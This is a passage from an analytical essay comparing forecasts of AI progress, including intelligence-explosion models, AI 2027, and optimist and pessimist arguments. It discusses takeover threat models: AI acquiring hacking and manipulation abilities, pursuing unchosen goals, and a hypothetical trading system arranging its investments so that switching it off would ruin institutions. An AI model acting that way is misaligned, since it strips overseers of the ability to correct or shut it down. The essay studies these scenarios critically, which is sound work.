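The equation is true by definition. If each unit of improvement takes ten hours of effort and people put in a hundred hours a week, the system gains ten units a week. The equation's predictions depend on how $O$ and $R$ change as $I$ rises. Bostrom expects effort to grow, at first because an AI near the human level would attract investment, and later because the AI would do much of the work. He uses "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement.

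How fast an AI's intelligence grows depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose that at the crossover an AI and its developers contribute equal effort, and that from then on the developers' effort stays fixed while the AI's grows in proportion to its intelligence. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. The developers alone would then double its intelligence every 18 months. The table compares Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance with two others that give the same initial speed.

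| Months after crossover | Intelligence if recalcitrance rises in proportion to it | If recalcitrance is constant | If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 18 | 2.1 | 3 | Infinite |

The last column matches the figures Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Constant recalcitrance leads to exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, says Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. Benthall thinks it quite plausible, since a system would presumably make the easy improvements before the hard ones.

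Benthall also complains that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. This matters because a change of units can make the explosion vanish. If we measure the system in the last column by $J = I/(I+1)$ instead of $I$, it goes from 0.5 to 1 in 18 months along an ordinary exponential curve, doubling once, though the system itself is unchanged. An infinite $I$ is alarming only if more $I$ means more of something that matters outside the equation, such as discoveries per month.

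The equation works better if $I$ stands for something narrower than intelligence. Benthall observes that an explosion requires only the abilities that help to improve intelligence. Bostrom, in the chapter covered in *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes different ways in which an intelligence can be super, such as being very fast or consisting of very many cooperating minds. If $I$ is just the rate at which a system does useful AI research, it has a sensible unit, and the equation describes a feedback loop that could exist even if there were no general scale of intelligence.

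But that loop only explains how AI would get better at AI research. To take over the world, it would also need some of what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include strategising, social manipulation and hacking. If ability lies on a single scale, a system high enough on it would have these too, because it would be good at everything. If not, pessimists have to argue that an AI brilliant at AI research would acquire the other skills, or build a system that had them. That is plausible, since AI researchers work on making AI good at new things, but it takes time, data and perhaps experience of the world outside the computer.

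The equation also doesn't show how near the crossover is. The reading-group guide, whose writer doubts that Bostrom's argument holds, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. This feedback is real but too small to count as an explosion. Improving a product does little to speed up the next improvement unless the product helps with most of its makers' work.

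### The dates and the danger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, replaces Bostrom's undefined $I$ with a series of jobs. In the accompanying *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Such an AI could do the coding involved in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. They then estimate how long people alone would take to reach each further milestone, and how much AI would speed up the work.

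| Milestone | Median forecast date | Human-only years to next milestone | How many times faster AI makes software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

Human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At 25 times the normal speed, that would take about nine months, and at 250 times the normal speed, less than a month. Because the speed-up grows along the way, the forecast time between the two is about four months.

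The scenario needs the human-level claim for coding and AI research, and it defines its later milestones by how far AI exceeds the best human professionals. It needs a steady trend mainly for its dates. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2035, the rest of the story could follow eight years late. The forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates without changing their minds about the danger. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario was published. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If it continued at 75%, the full automation of coding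 would arrive in mid-2027.

Their commitment to a single scale is also limited. The version of the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats each tenfold increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) as worth a fixed number of ECI points, but its makers say the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability “seems increasingly fraught”. They need such a number to calculate a date, but not to argue that an AI that does its developers' research could get out of control.

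*AI 2027* doesn't treat progress as self-driven either. Its story has alternative endings, and in one of them the developers keep racing. Even alignment, meaning that the AI has the goals its makers intended, doesn't guarantee a good result, because power would by default end up with a few dozen or so technology executives and American officials. The forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, but they might not. When forecasters at FutureSearch adapted the models in 2025, they expected superhuman coders to take longer, partly because of commercial incentives and government intervention.

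### Pessimists who expect the trend to break

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) hardly relies on a trend, because its argument is conditional: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose, and a sufficiently capable one would pursue them at humanity's expense. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is much easier to predict than the date or the route. They also want an international halt to the development of such systems, which would be pointless if progress took the same course whatever governments did. They don't treat intelligence as a single quantity either, so their argument requires only that machines can get far enough ahead of people in the abilities that decide a conflict.

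Yudkowsky has long objected to extrapolation. Computer chips used to double in density about every 18 months, but human engineers were designing them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his example of minds that run a million times faster than ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they also needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. They might still have to wait for factories and experiments, but on this view the trend depends on humans doing the research and ends when something else takes over.

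Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a much smoother course, though he gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff. He predicts that world output, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so people will see the revolution coming. Yudkowsky points to the evolution of humans. Going from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, to no great effect, but the similar step from chimpanzees to humans led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities were available but hadn't been made. AI companies do try to make their products useful, so they are less likely to overlook an easy way to make them ten times better. This seems a good reason to give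 the chimpanzee example less weight, though companies can't gradually improve a method that nobody has thought of yet. Even if progress is steady, AI would still be dangerous, though the danger would be less of a surprise.

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes departs further from the trend. He doubts that large language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects the danger to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to how the human brain learns. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance picture language models progressing smoothly to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, which he contrasts with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

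Critics have replied that a crude version of the new algorithm would come first, and that developers could combine it with language models, run it on enormous computers and improve it over months or years while many people watched. Byrnes answers that a brain-like algorithm may do nothing that language models can't until it is almost finished, much as a steam engine copied part by part might not run until the last part is in. Neither side can settle this by looking at today's models. Byrnes's worry doesn't rest on a rising ECI, so a flat one wouldn't reassure him.

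Byrnes gives up the trend but keeps something close to the idea of a single intelligence. He believes a fairly simple core can learn almost any job, and cites the eight billion people who share basically one brain design. If people's abilities turned out to depend on many specialised mechanisms that researchers had to reproduce separately, the sudden jump he expects would be much less likely. Intelligence pluralism may weaken his argument more than those of the other pessimists discussed here, even though he rejects the chart that critics of the line usually have in mind.

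### Catastrophe without human-level AI

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES, defines "prepotent AI" by its effects, without requiring human-level intelligence or any other minimum. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. A technology that copied itself rapidly and altered the atmosphere would qualify even if it couldn't hold a conversation. A collection of automated companies that people could no longer shut down might also qualify, even if none of them was especially clever.

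A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* describes a similar case on a smaller scale, in which a trading system might arrange its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it on would make them money. The system would need to be very good at finance and at blocking attempts to stop it, but not at much else.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative* (2025) describes a path to catastrophe that doesn't require even one overwhelming system. It contrasts the sudden takeover familiar from Bostrom with a slower process, in which AI-related harms such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption build up and interact. Society could survive each harm alone, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. This argument depends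 on none of the four claims. Systems of very different kinds and levels of ability can all contribute, and better systems might even make some of the harms less severe.

Giving up so much makes the conclusion harder to reach. Societies often repair damage, and many harms together can make the world much worse without killing everyone or permanently disempowering them. Kasirzadeh has to show that the harms would outpace the repairs. Critch and Krueger similarly need a reason, beyond its superior intelligence, to expect that something will be unstoppable.

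### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion without denying that there is a scale of intelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense and that AI may approach the human level, but he rejects the idea that AI will then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs more support than a few suggestive considerations. Fast growth often stops. For example, in a famous model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity in 2026.

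Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept doubling its chips' capacity only by spending far more on research. Bottlenecks could slow progress further. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Improving hardware also takes mines, factories and energy, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

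His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have led to roughly linear gains in performance.

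The evidence about linear gains is weaker than it looks. Elo ratings measure players' strength in chess and Go, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. As with the ECI and time horizons, whether "linear" or "exponential" seems the more natural description depends on the choice of axis.

The figures on chips can also be used against Thorstad. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold, which is roughly the fifth root of three million. If the chips had been doing the research, and their research output had grown any faster than the fifth root of their capacity, progress would have sped up despite diminishing returns. Thorstad could reply that research ability may grow even more slowly than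 that, and nobody knows whether it would. More hardware can run more copies of an AI researcher, but the copies would need some of the same hardware for their experiments. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and falling research productivity reflects only the growing difficulty.

Some forecasters also allow for the obstacles and still get a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but overall progress only five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They also allow for diminishing returns, so their estimates of how long humans alone would take lengthen from 4 years to 95. But they acknowledge that these estimates rest largely on intuition. Their 80% range for the final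 gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence extends past 2100. A model like this shows that bottlenecks don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but people who don't share the forecasters' intuitions needn't find one probable.

Thorstad is right that pessimists can't take an explosion for granted. But a brief burst could be dangerous even without sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. If AI made research ten times faster for one year and progress then stalled, governments would have had only one year to deal with ten years of change.

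He expects pessimists to fall back on arguments that don't need an intelligence explosion, and thinks these face extra problems. Slower progress gives rivals and governments time to respond, so one system is less likely to dominate. Weaker systems may be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. Even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. And if the threat is distant, safety work on today's technology may prove irrelevant. This last problem is less serious if forecasts for the next few years are anywhere near right. The other two remain, and the doubt about what weaker systems could do is the hardest for ARCHES and Kasirzadeh to overcome.

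### What depends on a single quantity

The arguments differ a good deal in what they take from the linear model:

| Argument | One scale | Steady trend | Self-driven path | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's explosion | For design ability | No | No | At designing machines |
| Yudkowsky's scale | Yes | No | No | A mark of little importance |
| Bostrom's equation | Yes, with meaningful units | No | Partly, after the crossover | As a starting point |
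| *AI 2027* | Mainly for the dates | Mainly for the dates | No | At coding and AI research |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No | No | No | No |
| Byrnes | Nearly, as a common core | No | No | Loosely |
| ARCHES | No | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh | No | No | No | No |

None of these arguments needs the full claim that AI progress follows a self-driven path. Most assume that competition will keep developers going unless somebody stops them, which is a prediction about how people will behave. Yudkowsky also thinks that developers with a wide range of aims would end up with similarly dangerous systems. But that is a claim about how badly training transmits developers' goals to AI systems, and it could be true even if developers had complete control over which abilities to build and when.

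If intelligence isn't one quantity, Bostrom's doubling times lose their meaning and Yudkowsky's long axis doesn't measure anything. The claim that an AI superhuman at AI research would also be superhuman at everything else then needs its own evidence. Arguments from a feedback loop in AI research don't require intelligence to be one quantity, because the loop's strength can be measured by how much faster research goes. Nor do arguments that start from particular abilities, such as hacking, designing pathogens or persuading people.

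Whether losing the single scale should be reassuring depends on how those abilities combine. If takeover requires five of them, and AI has a 50% chance of acquiring each by a certain date, the chance that it has all five by then could be 50% or about 3%. It is 50% if one underlying quantity drives all five, because AI then gets them together or not at all, and about 3% if they are independent. If there are instead five abilities that would each be enough for a catastrophe, the single quantity again gives 50%, but independence raises the chance of at least one to about 97%.

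Real cases are messier, but a Bostrom-style takeover is closer to the case in which AI needs every ability, because a system that can hack but can't plan, or can plan but can't hide, may well fail. Critics who deny that intelligence is one quantity therefore weaken the argument for that kind of takeover. ARCHES is closer to the case in which any one ability will do, provided that some single ability really is enough. If the critics are right, the danger in that case is greater, and we also lose a source of warning, because an AI that is still bad at many ordinary tasks may already have the one ability that matters.

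## What optimistic forecasts need from the line

One exceptional ability might be enough for an AI system to do great harm, but curing a disease takes a long series of successes. Somebody has to find the cause, design a drug, test it, manufacture it and persuade patients to take it, and a failure at any stage holds up everything after it. Optimists therefore have to show both that capable AI is coming and that it would bring benefits, and the linear model can only help them with the first.

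### Marginal returns to intelligence

The most careful case for the benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It starts from what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do from a computer. The developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expects this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He guesses that this would eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150.

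The estimate relies on an idea from economics. An extra pilot adds a lot to an air force with planes to spare, but almost nothing to one that has run out of planes. The marginal return to intelligence is likewise how much being smarter helps with a task while everything else stays the same. Amodei lists five things that can limit it:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells divide, and people answer messages, at their own pace.
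- Data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
- Human institutions and habits, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, which set a minimum energy for computation, for example.

Some of these limits loosen over time, because a clever enough researcher can design a cell experiment to replace a slow animal one. Amodei still expects them to matter a great deal. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will speed up the rest of science less than people imagine.

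Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. This evidence is suggestive at best. A researcher who makes one famous discovery also gets a better laboratory and more money, which may help them make the next, and a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have been impractical until a necessary instrument became affordable.

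Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Both mean progress at 100 times the normal pace or more, but a single year leaves less time for experiments, which take a minimum time and sometimes can't start until others finish. A million geniuses can pursue thousands of lines of research at once, but they still have to wait for a mouse to grow old.

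He is less confident outside the laboratory. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which would raise income per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. The same AI could therefore transform medicine and leave politics no better, and nobody could predict this from its capability scores.

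Amodei's argument depends little on the linear model. He assumes that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon and sets aside when. In a footnote, he also sets aside whether intelligence is one thing or many. He can do this because he considers the returns to intelligence separately for each field, and an AI that was brilliant at biology could cure diseases even if it was bad at writing novels.

### One bottleneck or many

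How much a country of geniuses could achieve depends on how scarce intelligence is compared with everything else progress requires. The philosopher Magnus Vinding contrasts two models of growth. In one, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological progress, so once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks, growth explodes and the economy may double within months or weeks. In the other, human thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside energy, factories, instruments and other tools, so growth continues roughly as before even if AI surpasses people at every cognitive task.

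A simple formula, which neither Vinding nor Amodei uses, shows how much depends on this:

$$P = I^{a} X^{1-a}$$

Here $P$ is the rate of progress, $I$ is the amount of intelligence applied to research, $X$ is everything else that research needs, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is how heavily progress depends on intelligence. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes if $I$ rises and $X$ stays fixed.

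| Value of $a$ | Ten times the intelligence | A hundred times the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

With $a$ at 0.2, even a hundredfold increase in intelligence speeds up progress only moderately. But $X$, which stands for everything else, could grow too. If AI eventually multiplied both intelligence and $X$ by ten, progress would be ten times faster whatever the value of $a$. Much of the disagreement is about how soon that could happen.

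Vinding favours the model with many bottlenecks. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while tools and culture have changed enormously, so he infers that better tools and culture removed the old limits on growth. Computers have also been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet growth in the world economy fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

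Both facts have another explanation. Although brains didn't improve, there were many more of them, and adding millions of AI researchers would be more like increasing the population than enlarging the brain. And if human thought is the main bottleneck, machines that take over only the arithmetic shouldn't speed things up much, because people still have to do the rest of the thinking. Vinding himself calls the decline in growth weak evidence.

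His preferred model challenges the human-level claim in particular. Someone who accepts the model can agree that people and machines can be ranked on one scale, that AI is rising steadily on it and that AI will soon pass us, but still deny that passing us would matter much for growth.

### Kurzweil's price of a brain

Kurzweil's forecast, unlike Amodei's, relies on a trend from start to finish. For *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed 1,000 dollars would buy. The speed doubled every three years early in the century and every year by its end. He then estimated the capacity of a human brain from its 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations a second:

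$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ calculations per second}$$

On his curve, 1,000 dollars would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. As with METR's time horizons, a large error in the starting estimate changes the dates only slightly. If the brain needs a hundred times as many calculations as he assumed, the dates move back by less than seven years, provided computing power per dollar doubles every year.

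Kurzweil doesn't expect any one technology to improve for ever. He predicted in 2001 that by 2019 engineers would no longer be able to shrink transistors, but that a new method, probably three-dimensional chips, would take over, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He quotes an IBM scientist, Randy Isaac, who thought Moore's law was just “a set of industry expectations and goals”. Kurzweil replies that computing was getting cheaper long before there was a chip industry. That is a good reply to Isaac, but it doesn't establish that progress drives itself. People in every generation wanted cheaper calculation and paid for it, so we can't tell from the curve what would have happened if they hadn't.

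The curve also measures calculations, not intelligence. Kurzweil calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, which would also need the right software. He thought the most compelling way to get that software was to copy the brain's design, eventually by sending robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries. He had no comparable curve for progress in software, and developers of large language models have since taken a different route. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book put human-level AI at around 2029 and a merger of people and computers at around 2045. The 2029 date could still prove accurate even if the software comes from a different method than the one he favored.

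Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they take an "intuitive linear" view, in which progress continues at today's rate. He appeared at events as the optimist opposite Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared that new technologies would leave no place for people, but he says he usually ended up defending Joy on what was feasible. When another panellist dismissed one of Joy's dangers as a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that accelerating progress would fit those hundred years into 25. He and Joy disagreed about whether to give up the research and about how things would turn out. In the same essay, Kurzweil predicts that progress will "literally get out of our control" but that superhuman machines will probably behave like "transcendent servants", though none of his curves supports the prediction about servants.

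### Straight lines and schoolchildren

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, updated the extrapolation in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and says that believing this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He measures those lines in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Better algorithms added a similar gain, since developers needed only about a third as much computing power to get the same result as they had the year before.

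Together these trends increase effective computing power tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, at about 100,000-fold, with a range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. He added a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which is harder to graph. It means removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model work through a problem step by step or use a computer.

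Aschenbrenner illustrates what all this would achieve by comparing AI models with schoolchildren. He likens GPT-2, from 2019, roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. By his reasoning, another jump of the same size should produce a model that outperforms people with doctorates. This argument depends on the one-scale claim, because it uses school years to measure machines as well as children. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed" and notes that GPT-4 had no long-term memory, which any preschooler has.

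Aschenbrenner's conclusion doesn't depend on comparing AI models to schoolchildren. He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and argues that millions of such systems could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Like *AI 2027*, his argument requires AI to reach human level in only one occupation, and direct tests of research ability would be better evidence of that than an analogy with school.

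Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the lines to continue indefinitely. By the end of the decade, a single computing cluster might cost a trillion dollars, and companies could hardly go on spending ten times more every few years. He therefore expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Developers might also run out of text to train on, and he saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that the 2027 date depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. It is fairly plain from Aschenbrenner's own account that the most important assumptions are that investors will keep paying for the trend and that researchers will keep finding ways round the obstacles.

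### Altman's logarithm

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, links rising intelligence to prosperity more directly than anyone else cited here. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, he credits recent progress to deep learning that "got predictably better with scale" and says superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from the essay's publication would be December 2032.

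Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) states that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential. Windows Central quotes these claims in *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*.

If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each equal step up takes ten times the resources of the one before. Developers can justify the spending only if the value of AI keeps up. Suppose the first step multiplies that value by five, the second by ten, and the third by twenty. After three steps, both the resources and the value have grown a thousandfold, and if the pattern continues, the value grows faster from then on. If every step had multiplied the value by five, the value would have grown only 125-fold.

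Altman's economic argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, although he seems to rely on one more than any other optimist because he puts intelligence into an equation. He has also said that AI feels as if it gains one standard deviation of IQ, or 15 points, every year, though according to Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* he called this "a vibe or spiritual answer". In the economic argument, if intelligence is just the logarithm of resources, then saying that value is super-exponential in intelligence means that value eventually grows faster than any fixed power of what developers spend. Anyone can check that claim without measuring intelligence, but it is very strong and can hardly remain true for long in a finite economy.

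In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started but that the singularity "happens bit by bit", TechRadar reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that, by default, everything will be "not fine". A gradual curve doesn't settle that disagreement, for the same reason that Kurzweil's didn't. TechRadar took Altman's essay to mean that AGI was now inevitable. But Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since said that their goal is to help people make better decisions, not to automate everything, according to TechRadar. That goal makes sense only if the developer has some say in what AI becomes.

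### Optimists who don't need a line

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's optimistic essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) treats AI as a tool that people build, own and control. He expects every child to have a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. His forecast requires AI tools to be useful and widely available, but not to reach any particular level of intelligence or improve on schedule. It also assumes that people will stay in control of the tools, which existential-risk pessimists doubt.

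In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later the same year, Andreessen endorses Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. But he wants people to advance technology deliberately to make the law come true, so his endorsement does little to support the idea that technology advances on its own.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects the self-driven path more clearly. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't always lead to the best one. He wants people to advance defensive technologies first, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. These would be worth having even if AI stopped improving. Defence can be hard to separate from attack, since a program that finds security flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them.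 Buterin relies on something like the human-level claim only for his fears, when he worries that AI could overtake human abilities and displace people as the dominant species.

### How the target changes the date

Forecasts of AGI can be decades apart partly because forecasters define AGI differently. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He defines this as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he proposes is whether a system given only the knowledge available in 1911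 could derive general relativity.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
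| Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | Possibly as early as 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | Able to do all of an AI researcher's work | Plausible by 2027 |
| Legg | Able to do typical human cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

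The word "every" can account for a lot of the delay. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to outdo good professionals in 95% of these occupations by 2030 and in the last one by 2050. The forecaster would say 2030 or earlier if asked about "most occupations" and 2050 if asked about "every occupation". If AI improved at everything in step, the two dates would be close together.

The experts' date is also conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century. Someone who thinks AI may not reach it by then would give a later date for a 50% chance overall.

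But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, and some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Deriving general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911 is surely harder than beating a good accountant, yet Hassabis expects his AGI about two decades before the experts expect theirs. He spoke in October 2026, while the panel answered in April and May, so he had seen newer results. He and Legg also work for a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them inside information and perhaps a reason for optimism.

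### How much the optimists need

| Optimist | One scale | Steady trend | Self-driven path | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | For computing power | Yes | Nearly | As the capacity of a brain |
| Aschenbrenner | Only for the school analogy | Until about 2030 | No | At AI research |
| Altman | In his wording | Yes | Partly | Loosely |
| Amodei | No | No | Partly | As a starting point, field by field |
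| Andreessen | No | No | No | No |
| Buterin | No | No | No | Only for his fears |

The optimists depend on the steady-trend claim more than the pessimists do. Kurzweil, Aschenbrenner and Altman largely make forecasts about timing, so if the trend broke, they would have little left to support except the hope that AI will eventually be very good. A broken trend would delay the benefits Amodei describes, but it wouldn't refute his account of them. That account would be weakened more if medical progress turned out to depend mostly on slow trials and scarce data, however clever the researchers were.

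Amodei also belongs to both camps. His essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI as his essay on its benefits. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that governments should be able to block risky training and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In 2024, though, he wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it. The two views are compatible if market forces determine roughly where AI is heading but people can still choose how fast it gets there and what precautions they take. In that case, anyone who extrapolates the trend also has to forecast those choices.

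## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Every forecast of rising intelligence assumes that intelligence comes in larger and smaller amounts, which intelligence pluralists deny. They think people, ants and language models have different abilities suited to different circumstances, so asking which is most intelligent is a bit like asking whether a hammer is a better tool than a thermometer. If they are right, a better benchmark couldn't support the claim that intelligence has a single scale, because there would be no single quantity to measure.

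The idea is older than language models. The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in 1983 that people have multiple intelligences. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", a remark quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Chollet still wanted to measure intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knows and how unfamiliar the tasks are.

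### What realists and pluralists believe

Oldenburg and colleagues divide each position into three claims. Realists believe that one computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, that we can understand each one only in the surroundings where it developed, and that ranking different kinds of system by intelligence is impossible or meaningless. Some researchers fall in between. For example, they may think a universal process exists but test each ability separately because nobody has a workable universal test.

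Desert ants are one of the pluralists' best examples. An ant searching for food in a featureless landscape keeps track of the distance and direction of each stretch it walks, and uses them to work out a direct route back. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away in a straight line. This method, called path integration, would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and an animal does better to remember landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues think realists must therefore accept either that there is no best way to navigate, or that the best way depends on the surroundings and so isn't universal.

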